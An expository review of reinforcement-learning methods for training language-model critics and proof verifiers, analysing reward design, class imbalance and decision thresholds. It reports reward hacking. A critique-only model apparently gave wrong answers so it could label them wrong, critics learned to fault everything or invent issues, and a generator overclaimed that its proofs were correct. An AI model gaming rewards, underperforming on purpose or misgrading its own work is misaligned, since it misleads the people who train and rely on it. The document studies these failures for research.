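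Xi and colleagues suggest that all three rewards target helpfulness but not discrimination. That seems right, and we can also work out whether each reward makes the critic too cautious or too eager.

Let s be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s′ be the same for the revision. The improvement reward is then s′ − s. By the time the critic starts writing, s is already settled. If π(c | x, y) is the probability that the critic writes critique c about answer y to question x, training follows the gradient

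E[(s′ − s) ∇log π(c | x, y)] = E[s′ ∇log π(c | x, y)] − s · E[∇log π(c | x, y)].

The last average is zero because the probabilities of all possible critiques add up to 1. Making some critiques more likely must make others less likely by the same total. The improvement reward therefore pushes the critic in the same direction, on average, as the revision reward. In *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course, Brunskill (2026) derives the general rule that subtracting a quantity that depends only on the situation, not on what the model does, leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

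The two rewards match even more closely under REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the algorithm behind Critique-RL. As Dong (2025) explains in *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, the algorithm subtracts from each attempt's reward the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt. Suppose four critiques of a right answer lead to three right revisions and one wrong one. The revision rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the improvement rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. With either set of rewards, each critique that led to a right revision scores +1/3 after the subtraction, and the other scores −1.

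The correction reward does change what the critic learns, because it gives wrong first answers five times the weight of right ones. A right revision earns 1 more than a wrong revision if the first answer was wrong, but only 0.2 more if the first answer was right. The effect is like having five times as many wrong first answers in the training mix. The 3B actor initially gets 66% of GSM8K's test questions right, and with this weighting, a similar set of answers would act as if only 28% were right. GRPO would cancel the effect within any group of critiques of the same answer, because it divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.2 and 0 give the same scores as rewards of 1 and 0.

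The weighting matters most when the critic is unsure. Suppose that when the critic faults an answer, the actor fixes 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 40% of the right ones, and that approval changes nothing. To earn the most, the critic should fault an answer only if the chance that it is wrong is above a certain threshold:

| Reward | Fault the answer if the chance that it is wrong is above |
|---|---|
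| Revision or improvement | 67% |
| Correction | 29% |
| 1 for a right verdict | 50% |

The cautious threshold of 67% also gives the best accuracy, because with this actor, faulting more answers would do more harm than good. So caution isn't necessarily a defect in the reward. But the revision reward is a poor way to train a critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. In this example, a critique that correctly faults a wrong answer gets no reward 80% of the time because the actor fails to fix the error. From a signal this noisy, a critic can probably learn to object more or less often much sooner than it learns to tell which answers are wrong. Objecting less often improves its verdicts on right answers and worsens them on wrong ones, and objecting more often does the reverse, which is the pattern Xi and colleagues saw.

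One way to reduce the noise is to have the actor revise several times after each critique and count the correct revisions. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) reports that this improved both the critiques and the model's own answers.

### Rewarding the verdict first

Critique-RL instead rewards the verdict directly, in two stages of 500 training steps each. In the first stage, the critic earns v, which is 1 if its verdict on the answer is right and 0 if not. Training maximises the average of

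v − β · KL(fine-tuned critic ‖ critic now).

As in SCoRe, the KL term penalises the critic for moving far from where it started. The actor's revisions play no part yet. The second stage continues from the resulting critic and maximises the average of

s′ + β₁v − β₂ · KL(stage-one critic ‖ critic now).

The critic now earns reward for correct revisions, while the other two terms discourage it from losing its learned ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Xi and colleagues give β₁ as 0.2 in their main text but 0.9 in an appendix, so it is unclear whether a correct verdict counted for a fifth as much as a correct revision or nine-tenths as much. In the example above, adding the verdict reward would lower the threshold from 67% to 60% with β₁ = 0.2 and to 54% with β₁ = 0.9.

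Later papers reuse parts of this design. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, combines a reward for accurate scoring with one for useful feedback. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a critic of web pages in the same two stages, but gives passing and failing requirements equal weight so that the critic can't do well by always choosing the more common verdict.

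### Results on maths problems

The table compares Critique-RL with ordinary fine-tuning and with critics trained with the Retroformer and CTRL methods. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Each cell gives accuracy after revision, then discrimination, the share of verdicts that were right.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B: none | 36.9% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| 3B: fine-tuning | 44.2% / 66.5% | 69.1% / 76.3% | 46.5% / 62.0% |
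| 3B: Retroformer | 44.5% / 65.1% | 70.5% / 77.6% | 51.2% / 58.4% |
| 3B: CTRL | 46.1% / 69.3% | 70.6% / 76.7% | 53.5% / 62.2% |
| 3B: Critique-RL | 48.6% / 82.8% | 75.9% / 87.4% | 56.7% / 69.9% |
| 7B: none | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| 7B: fine-tuning | 51.8% / 67.6% | 78.8% / 79.4% | 59.4% / 68.7% |
| 7B: Retroformer | 52.3% / 68.0% | 80.8% / 77.1% | 63.4% / 70.6% |
| 7B: CTRL | 53.9% / 71.4% | 81.3% / 83.4% | 65.0% / 71.7% |
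| 7B: Critique-RL | 58.4% / 85.2% | 87.7% / 90.4% | 65.7% / 78.1% |

Critique-RL has the best figures in every column, and its lead in discrimination is large. On MATH, the 3B critic trained with CTRL judged answers correctly 69.3% of the time, not much more than the 63.1% it would have scored by faulting every answer. Critique-RL's lead in accuracy is smaller but mostly convincing. The exception is the 7B result on AQuA, where Critique-RL beat CTRL by only two of the 254 test questions.

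The baselines also differ in their algorithms. Retroformer uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict rewards. Xie and colleagues found that this network's predictions were unstable when they trained critics with PPO. Since the rewards of Retroformer and CTRL are equivalent on average, the gap between their rows probably comes from the algorithms or chance.

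Xi and colleagues also tried training the 7B actor itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought it to 49.8% on MATH. A majority vote over 12 of its answers scored 56.8%, still below the 58.4% that Critique-RL reached with one answer, one critique and one revision. Their version of SCoRe scored 56.5%, which is close for a method that needs only one model.

### Is the gain due to better verdicts?

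A further test suggests that Critique-RL's lead over CTRL comes mainly from more useful feedback rather than better verdicts. Xi and colleagues gave every critic an oracle that supplied the correct verdict, so the critic only had to provide useful feedback. This should have narrowed the lead if it came mainly from verdicts, but the lead widened in all six comparisons. For the 3B models on MATH, it grew from 2.5 points to 3.1, with accuracies of 53.3% and 50.2% when using the oracle. Assuming the oracle prevented any right answer from being changed to a wrong one, the actor fixed 26% of its wrong answers with feedback from Critique-RL and 21% with feedback from CTRL.

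So the better feedback seems to matter more. Xi and colleagues conclude that training a critic to judge answers correctly also makes its feedback more helpful. This is plausible, because a critic that can locate an error can both reject the answer and explain how to fix it. But in one of their examples, the critic found the error after the first stage and still gave a poor suggestion, so the revision was wrong. After the second stage, it found the same error and gave advice that led to the right answer.

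Xi and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of the method at a time, and the results are consistent with this account. The table gives accuracy, then discrimination, for the 3B models.

| Version | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6% / 82.8% | 56.7% / 69.9% |
| First stage only | 45.9% / 78.7% | 54.7% / 68.2% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% / 79.7% | 53.9% / 66.5% |
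| No verdict reward or KL penalty in stage two | 47.3% / 77.7% | 53.5% / 61.6% |
| Improvement reward in stage two | 48.2% / 82.6% | 53.9% / 68.4% |
| Correction reward in stage two | 47.7% / 82.0% | 54.7% / 68.4% |

Compared with fine-tuning, the first stage raised discrimination on MATH by 12.2 points but accuracy by only 1.7 points. The second stage raised discrimination less and accuracy more than the first did.

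The version with the improvement reward should do as well as the full method on average, but it scored 0.4 points lower on MATH and 2.8 points lower on AQuA. Differences of roughly that size can therefore arise by chance, and most of the accuracy differences on AQuA are no larger. On MATH, skipping the first stage lowered the score by only one point, so rewarding verdicts at all may matter more than rewarding them first. A second round of both stages raised accuracy on MATH to 51.0% and discrimination to 86.5%, which suggests that some of the benefit of two stages comes simply from more training.

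The clearest sign that discrimination and helpfulness conflict comes from removing the verdict reward and KL penalty in the second stage, so that only the revision was rewarded. The critic's discrimination then fell below its level after the first stage, by 1.0 point on MATH and 6.6 points on AQuA.

Xi and colleagues also had GPT-4o examine 600 critiques that had led to successful corrections. It judged that 96.2% had the correct verdict and 93.3% were of high quality. Because the sample contained only successes, these figures don't measure how often the critic invents errors in correct answers.

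### Stronger actors and harder problems

Xi and colleagues paired their 7B critics with an actor model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that correctly answered 84.6% of a 500-problem sample of MATH. The fine-tuned, Retroformer and CTRL critics judged answers correctly 83.4% to 84.8% of the time, about as often as if they had approved every answer. Critique-RL reached 93.0%, but it raised the actor's accuracy by only 2.0 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 for the others.

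On TheoremQA, which asks questions about theorems in maths, science and finance, the same actor got 21.6% right. Critique-RL's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, more than twice as often as any other critic's, but a critic that faulted every answer would have scored 78.4%. Revision raised accuracy with all four critics, by 7.4 points with CTRL's and by up to 8.8 with the others. CTRL's critic seems to have approved nearly every answer, so most of the improvement probably came from giving the actor a second attempt, or a chance to finish or reformat its answer.

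AIME 2025 was harder still. A different 7B actor got 6.7% of the problems right, and a fine-tuned critic gave the right verdict 6.7% of the time, the same rate it would get by approving every answer. Critique-RL raised this to 30.1%, so it caught at most a third of the wrong answers. The actor's accuracy after revision was 8.5% with Critique-RL and 7.5% with the fine-tuned critic. Training on verdicts made the critic less likely to approve wrong answers, but it still approved most of them when the problems were much too hard for it.

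### Summaries, where no rule can check the answer

A program can't check a summary against a reference answer as it can a number. To test Critique-RL on news summaries, Xi and colleagues replaced the reference with a reward model, a separate model that has learned to predict which texts people prefer. It scores each summary, and they rescale the result to run from 1 to 10. The critic comments on the summary, gives its own score from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. Its verdict reward is

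max(0, 1 − |critic's score − reward model's score| / δ),

where δ is the largest error that can still earn anything. If δ were 2, a critic that was half a point off would earn 0.75. The second stage adds the reward model's score for the revised summary.

Training on 5,000 articles reduced the critic's average error from 2.77 points to 0.98. On the reward model's original scale, first summaries scored 19.69, revisions with the untrained critic 19.94, and revisions with the trained critic 20.81.

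The method therefore works with graded scores as well as right-or-wrong verdicts. But the same reward model was used to train and test the critic, so the critic may have learned that model's preferences, including any that people don't share. The smaller error is also ambiguous, because a critic could get a fairly small error by giving every summary an average score. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a different reward for such tasks. A judge reads the critique and both versions, then assesses whether the critique found a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it. This could keep a critique from getting credit for an improvement it didn't cause, though the reward still depends on the judge's preferences.

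### How far the results carry over

Xi and colleagues, who first posted this work in October 2025, tested critics with 3 and 7 billion parameters, mostly on short maths problems. They report the best results from each training stage, which probably inflates the figures a little. With a 32-billion-parameter critic, CTRL greatly reduced the number of spoiled programs without a separate reward for verdicts. This suggests that the revision reward may be enough for larger models, at least in programming, but these experiments don't compare the two approaches at that size.

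Keeping the actor fixed makes it easy to tell what the critic has learned, but developers usually want to improve the actor too. The critic's feedback could then become outdated as the actor stops making old mistakes and starts making new ones. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) therefore trains both together, and reports more stable training and more success on long tasks. Its critic also gets extra reward for small improvements to attempts that were already good.

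## Generation and Critique RL: class balance in reinforcement learning

Critique-RL held the answering model fixed and trained only the critic. Generation and Critique RL (GC-RL) trains a single model to answer questions and critique its own answers, with rewards for both in the same update. Yang, Wang and colleagues introduce the method in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026). They also examine a problem that any such method faces, which is that a critic trained mostly on wrong answers can do well by calling everything wrong.

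### Answering and critiquing in one update

Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes five answers to each question in a batch. An answer earns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't.
2. A filter drops the question if all five answers are right or all five are wrong. Otherwise it picks one right answer and one wrong one at random and stores them.
3. The model writes five critiques of each of a batch of stored answers. A critique earns 0.7 if its verdict is right and 0 if it isn't.
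4. GRPO updates the model on the new answers and critiques together.

Without the filter, five critiques of each answer would make 25 critiques per question, and the model would get far more practice at critiquing than at answering. The filter reduces the number of critiques to ten at most.

The untrained models often ignored the required format and reasoned poorly in their critiques. Yang and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 1,885 critiques and fine-tuned each model on the 1,339 that had the right format and verdict. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 16,000 maths questions with known answers.

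### Why a critic learns to call everything wrong

When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, about 10% of its answers were right early in training and about 45% late in training. Suppose the critic saw a random sample of these answers. Let m be the share that are right, P₁ the chance that the critic upholds a right answer, and P₂ the chance that it faults a wrong one. Its average reward is

0.7 × [mP₁ + (1 − m)P₂].

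When m is 10%, a critic that always says "wrong" earns 0.63 out of a possible 0.7. A critic that judges 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers correctly earns only 0.56, although it is far more useful. When m is 45%, the critic that always says "wrong" earns 0.385, while the better critic still earns 0.56.

The incentive to find fault also affects critics that are far from either extreme. Yang and colleagues assume that P₁ + P₂ stays roughly constant from one step to the next, so one can rise only if the other falls. Lowering P₁ by ten points and raising P₂ by ten then adds 0.056 to the average reward when m is 10%, but only 0.007 when m is 45%. The incentive is therefore eight times as strong early on, and it would reverse if more than half of the answers were right.

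Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, trained models without an answer key, treating the most common of many answers as the right one. When they combined this with PAG's method, in which a model checks its answer and then revises it, a small Llama model ended up rejecting almost every answer. Its accuracy after revision fell from around 45% to nearly zero, and the accuracy of its first answers collapsed too. Training didn't collapse with their own method, which gives the critic equal numbers of answers labelled right and wrong. That method also replaced PPO with GRPO, so balance may not be the only reason.

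The same effect can make a critic look better than it is. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, had already rewarded answers and verdicts in the same update, without balancing right and wrong answers. On AIME 2024, their 1.5-billion-parameter model got only 2.9% of answers right, but 85.0% of its verdicts were right. A critic that faulted every answer could have scored up to 97%. An otherwise identical model without the critique training got only 5.0% of its verdicts right, apparently because it approved nearly everything. On MATH, the trained model got 54.6% of answers and 75.9% of verdicts right, so it had also learned to tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

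### Filtering or reweighting

One remedy is the filter, and another is to keep the random sample but give a larger reward for correct verdicts on the rarer kind of answer. Yang and colleagues tried a reward of 0.35/m for upholding a right answer and 0.35/(1 − m) for faulting a wrong one, where m is the share of answers that are right. When m is 10%, these rewards are 3.5 and 0.39. Always saying "right" or always saying "wrong" then gets an average reward of 0.35, while perfect verdicts still average 0.7.

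They compared the options on Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over five maths benchmarks. Half of the answers in the critique test were right.

| Training | Answer accuracy | Critique accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.7% | – |
| Answers and critiques, random sample | 57.3% | 74.9% |
| The same, with reweighted rewards | 58.0% | 77.4% |
| The same, with the filter | 59.3% | 78.6% |

The imbalance hurt the critic, but it still scored above the 50% that a critic faulting everything would have scored. Perhaps the rising share of right answers weakened the incentive to find fault before the critic reached that point. Adding critiques from a random sample improved answers by only 0.6 points over training on answers alone, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement in answers came with the filter.

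The filter may have beaten reweighting because it balances right and wrong answers within each question. In a random sample, a critic can often guess the verdict from the question alone, since answers to hard questions are usually wrong. Reweighting by the overall share of right answers doesn't prevent this. The filter does, because it keeps one right and one wrong answer per question, so the critic has to read the answer. Reweighting also makes training noisier when right answers are scarce, as a few examples then carry most of the weight. However, the gap between the two methods is only 1.2 points, and Yang and colleagues built the critique test in the same way as the filtered training data, with one right and one wrong answer per question, which favors the filter.

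Other teams have adopted similar remedies. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, put equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every batch, because their model's answers were mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. For the same reason, *LaSeR* (2025) recalculates the weight of each kind of answer at every step.

### When should a critic uphold an answer?

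We can work out exactly how a reward affects a critic that is unsure. Suppose it earns a for upholding a right answer, b for faulting a wrong one, and nothing for a wrong verdict. If the answer has probability q of being right, saying "right" earns aq on average and saying "wrong" earns b(1 − q). The critic should therefore say "right" when

q > b / (a + b).

This is a case of a general rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives for any choice between two labels. The critic's threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b. A reward of 0.7 instead of 1 for any right verdict therefore gives critiques less weight than answers but leaves the threshold at 50%.

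Yang and colleagues tried two unequal settings to see whether they could control the critic's behaviour. They measured precision (the share of upheld answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the critic upholds).

| Reward for upholding a right answer | Reward for faulting a wrong answer | Uphold if the chance of being right is above | Effect on precision | Effect on recall |
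|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.57 | Higher | Lower |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.43 | Lower | Higher |

Both shifts are in the direction the rule predicts. With the higher threshold, the critic approves fewer wrong answers but faults more right ones. The reward settings are mild compared with the existing class imbalance. Rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 have the same effect on the threshold as keeping the rewards equal and lowering the share of right answers in the training data from 50% to 43%.

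The success of unequal rewards is a little surprising, because GRPO cancels any difference between a and b when it compares critiques of the same answer, as it would with Critique-RL's correction reward. Reweighting would also have no effect in that case. Yang and colleagues say they put answers and critiques into the same group before calculating scores, which would preserve the difference. With ordinary groups, the unequal rewards probably wouldn't have this effect, but the filter would still work because it changes which answers the critic sees.

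### The right balance depends on the use

Putting the reweighted rewards into the rule gives a simple result. With a = 0.35/m and b = 0.35/(1 − m),

b / (a + b) = m.

The threshold becomes the base rate, the share of right answers among those the critic sees. When 10% of answers are right, the critic should uphold any answer with more than a 10% chance of being right. Filtering has much the same effect, since Elkan shows that changing the number of examples of one kind can move the threshold just as changing their weight does. In this example, keeping one ninth of the wrong answers would also move the threshold from 50% to 10%.

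Yang and colleagues call the reweighted reward unbiased, which is true for a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, prove that a threshold at the base rate is best for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. For ordinary accuracy, the best threshold is 50% whatever the base rate. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports that as the share of one class in a small dataset varied from 5% to 50%, the threshold with the best balanced accuracy moved with it, which fits the result for balanced accuracy.

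A critic can do well on a balanced test but badly in use. Suppose a critic can tell only whether an answer looks sound, and that 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones do. If it faults only the answers that look unsound, it scores 75% on a balanced test, compared with 50% for a critic that always gives the same verdict. But if only 10% of the answers it sees in use are right, its verdicts are correct 71% of the time, while a critic that faults every answer is correct 90% of the time.

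The effect on the answers matters more. Suppose, as in the Critique-RL example, that revising the answers the critic faults corrects 20% of the wrong ones and makes 40% of the right ones wrong. The table gives the change in the number of right answers per 100 questions.

| First answers right | Fault every answer | Fault those that look unsound | Uphold every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +14.0 | +11.8 | 0 |
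| 50% | −10.0 | +3.0 | 0 |
| 90% | −34.0 | −5.8 | 0 |

The critic that scores highest on the balanced test is the best choice only in the middle row. Revising every answer works better when the model is nearly always wrong, and leaving every answer alone works better when it is nearly always right, unless the critic becomes much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No fixed training mix can suit all three cases, whether an even split or the 2:1 ratio from Self-Critique Fine-Tuning.

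A developer could train a critic on balanced data and adjust its probabilities later. Elkan gives a formula for updating a probability when the base rate changes, assuming that right answers and wrong answers each still look the same as before. The formula multiplies the old odds (the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong) by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. In the example, an answer that looks unsound has a 22% chance of being right when half of all answers are right. When 90% are right, the base-rate odds rise from 1 to 9 and that chance rises to 72%, so an accurate critic should uphold the answer despite its appearance. This adjustment requires a probability, but GC-RL's critic gives only a verdict.

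### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Even with balanced classes, rewarding verdicts also rewards guessing, because half of all guesses are right. Guessing the answer to an open-ended maths question, by contrast, almost never earns a reward. As a rough illustration, suppose a critic either works out the correct verdict or tosses a coin. To reach GC-RL's 78.6%, it would toss a coin for about 43% of answers, and about 27% of its correct verdicts would be luck.

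Some of this noise averages out over training, because a critic that gives the correct verdict every time still earns twice as much reward on average as one that picks verdicts at random. A critique that rejects a wrong answer for an invented issue is a worse problem, because it earns the full reward every time and more training doesn't correct it. DeepSeekMath-V2 addresses this by checking the critique's reasons directly.

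Yang and colleagues rewarded each critique for its verdict and added a bonus if the revision it led to was correct. The bonus was 0.1 if the critique had confirmed the original answer and 0.7 if it had found fault with that answer. They used only one revision per critique to save computation, and this was enough to improve both answers and verdicts.

The bonus has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. As the paper defines it, the bonus depends on the verdict but not on whether the verdict was right.

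| First answer | Verdict | Reward for the verdict | Bonus if the revision is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The critic loses only 0.1 for a false criticism if the model ignores it and keeps its right answer. With the same 20% of wrong answers fixed and 40% of right ones spoiled, the critic would earn the most by faulting every answer with less than a 69% chance of being right. To maximise the number of right answers after revision, it should fault only those with less than a 33% chance. The small bonus for upholding an answer has an obvious purpose, since a right answer that nobody criticises will usually stay right without the critique's help. But combining it with such a small penalty encourages over-critiquing, and the reported accuracy on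 a balanced test wouldn't show whether the critic objects too often.

### Did the model fail on purpose?

Yang and colleagues also trained models with rewards for critiques but none for answers. This worked when the critic trained on a fixed set of answers collected in advance, but went badly wrong when it trained on the model's own new answers. They write that the model "seems to identify a shortcut", deliberately giving wrong answers and then labelling them all wrong. Wrong answers are easy to produce, and labelling them correctly as wrong can earn the full reward of 0.7 each time.

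This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. The incentive exists, but it isn't clear that the model was failing on purpose. In this version, only the critiques update the model, so no update directly reinforces a wrong answer for making the later verdict easy. Training on critiques may instead have damaged the model's ability to answer, since nothing in the reward protected it. More wrong answers would then have made "wrong" more likely to be the correct verdict, and learning to write "wrong" every time could have damaged the answers further. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to see whether the model still solved the problems when it had no indication that it would have to critique its answers.

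The filter should make the shortcut much less rewarding. It discards questions that the model always gets wrong, and on the remaining pairs a critic that always says "wrong" gets only half of the possible reward. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they used the filter in this experiment. In joint training, the reward for right answers further discourages wrong ones. The model's own new answers also worked better than a fixed set in that setting.

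Chen and colleagues show that training only on verdicts about a model's own new answers can work. They discarded questions with no right answer and balanced each batch. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained without any reward for answers, averaged 38.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training on answers, and used about a quarter as many tokens. But the ordinary training may have been weak, since it left the model at 70.9% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, while Liu, Liang and colleagues measured 73.8% for the same model with no further training. It is safer to conclude that training on verdicts didn't teach the model to give wrong answers.

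The opposite collapse can occur when the model's own verdict serves as the reward for its answers. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model check its responses against a list of requirements and rewarded it for responses it rated highly. The model became more lenient, and its accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They stabilised training with labelled examples and a penalty for approving responses too often. GC-RL avoids this problem by comparing both answers and verdicts with a known answer.

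### Does joint training produce better answers?

Yang and colleagues ran the full comparison on five models. All figures are averages over the same five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Answers: before RL | Answers: critique-only | Answers: answer-only | Answers: GC-RL | Critiques: critique-only | Critiques: GC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.1% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 33.9% | 57.0% | 59.6% |
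| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.3% | 21.7% | 40.4% | 43.2% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 48.3% | 56.7% | 59.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.3% | 20.1% | 37.9% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 43.4% | 53.8% | 56.0% | 70.9% | 74.9% |

GC-RL's answers scored 2.2 to 2.8 points higher than those from answer-only training on every model. That consistency is more convincing than a single large gain would be. GC-RL's verdicts were also better than those of the critique-only models, though the smallest model still scored only about ten points above chance.

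The comparison used the same questions for each method but not the same amount of computation. GC-RL generates critiques as well as answers, and Yang and colleagues found that it converged more slowly. Answer-only training might close some of the gap if the extra computation were used to generate more answers.

Other teams report mixed results. Liu, Liang and colleagues used far fewer critiques than answers, and found that adding critiques to the same update raised average answer accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues found that mixing the two tasks in each update lowered their 7-billion-parameter model's average from 38.9% to 37.2%, while alternating between periods of answering and critiquing raised it to 40.3%. Much of the loss from mixing came from two small competition tests, so it may be partly noise. With their smaller models, mixing made little difference or helped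 slightly, and alternating did better each time.

The critique results are weaker evidence about self-critique than the method's name suggests, because the test answers came from three other Qwen2.5 models. The accuracy figures also cover only the verdicts, not how many answers GC-RL's critiques would fix or spoil. All the trained models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all the training and testing was in mathematics. The method needs questions whose answers a program can check, because its filter depends on which answers are right.

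## DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding an honest grade of one's own proof

GC-RL compares each answer with a known one, but a proof often has no final answer to compare. Even when there is one, a model can reach it through faulty reasoning, so a grader has to check every step. Proof assistants such as Lean do this automatically, but only for proofs written in a formal language.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and to grade them itself. They did so because their proof generator, when asked to write a proof and judge it in the same response, tended to claim that the proof was correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could improve a proof in response to the verifier's criticism, but it didn't judge its own work as strictly as the verifier did.

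### The verifier and the meta-verifier

The verifier is a critic that reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives one of three grades:

- **1:** the proof is complete and rigorous.
- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but there are minor errors or missing details.
- **0:** the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of the proofs. They then trained the verifier with GRPO. If the mathematician's grade is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier receives a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, as long as it follows the required format.

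This reward has the same loophole as GC-RL's reward for verdicts, because a correct grade earns the full reward even if it rests on an invented issue. OpenAI's code-reviewing critics invent issues too. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 888 proofs that experts had annotated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had wrong or incomplete explanations.

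To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's analyses and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It checks whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the grade. Its score, m, is 0 if every reported issue is invented and 0.5 if only some are. A sound analysis gets 1. The verifier's reward then becomes

(1 − |s′ − s|) · m.

After training with this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that this particular model scores highly. Kong and colleagues provide some independent support for this approach. They trained one verifier with a reward for the verdict alone and another with a reward for both the verdict and the reasons. The second rejected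 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones, though the test had only 94 proofs.

Meta-verification discourages over-critiquing much more than under-critiquing. Its instructions are to accept the verifier's error analysis whenever it reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the reward for the right grade discourages the verifier from missing errors.

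The threshold rule from the GC-RL section shows how this affects an uncertain verifier. Suppose a proof is either correct or fatally flawed, and the verifier's objections to flawed proofs get an average quality score of m. Approving a correct proof earns a reward of 1 and rejecting a flawed one earns m on average, so the verifier should reject the proof only if the chance of a flaw is above 1/(1 + m). This threshold is 50% if its objections are always sound, but 67% if m is 0.5. A verifier that detects signs of a flaw but can't identify it may therefore earn more reward by approving the proof.

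### Rewarding the self-assessment

The generator starts from the trained verifier's weights. It writes a proof, then an analysis of that proof and a grade, s′. The verifier supplies its own grade for the proof, s, and a quality score for the analysis, m. The generator earns

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m.

The table gives the reward when the analysis gets full marks for quality.

| Verifier's grade | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
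|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A correct proof earns 1.00 if the generator grades it as correct and 0.76 if the generator grades it 0. A failed proof earns 0.24 if the generator grades it as failed and nothing if it grades it as correct. Unlike critique-only training in GC-RL, this reward gives the model no incentive to fail on purpose, because even a correct proof with the wrong grade earns far more than a failed proof with the right one.

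The weight of 0.24, though small, can matter a great deal under GRPO. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, the model learns nothing from a reward for the proof alone. But if the model admits failure in some attempts, those earn 0.24 and the others earn nothing, and GRPO's rescaling makes this difference count as much as one between 1 and 0. The signal for honesty is therefore strong on problems the model can't solve, where the incentive to claim success falsely is greatest.

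Shao and colleagues don't compare generators trained with and without the self-assessment reward, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

### What the grade means

A reward based on absolute error favours the median of the grades the proof might deserve, so the generator's grade isn't a probability that the proof is right. Suppose the generator could report any number between 0 and 1. Raising its grade slightly would reduce the error if the true grade is higher and increase it by the same amount if the true grade is lower. The generator should therefore keep raising its grade until the true grade is as likely to be below it as above it, which is the median.

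Take a proof with a 70% chance of deserving 1 and a 30% chance of deserving 0. Reporting r earns, on average,

0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r,

which is highest when r is 1. The best report would also be 1 if the chance of success were 51% or 99%. A reward based on squared error, 1 − (s′ − s)², would instead be highest at r = 0.7, the actual probability.

The median can also be an unlikely grade. If the chances of 0, 0.5 and 1 are 40%, 15% and 45%, the best grade to report is 0.5. The quality score complicates this further because it lowers the reward for reporting a flaw that the generator can't explain. A self-grade of 1 therefore shows only that the model assigns the proof a better than even chance of being right. Grading the same proof many times can give a better estimate of that chance, because the model may find different flaws each time.

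### Refinement and competition results

Shao and colleagues used the self-grades in two ways on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In sequential refinement, the generator rereads its proof and analysis and tries to fix the flaws. It stops when it gives its proof a 1 or has made the maximum number of attempts. Average proof scores rose substantially as this maximum increased from one to eight. The researchers also ran 32 separate chains of attempts for each problem and picked the proof with the highest self-assigned grade. The chosen proofs scored well above the average.

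The final verifier produced the scores in both tests, and a similar verifier had supplied the training reward. These scores show that the generator could predict and satisfy the verifier, which isn't quite the same as judging proofs correctly.

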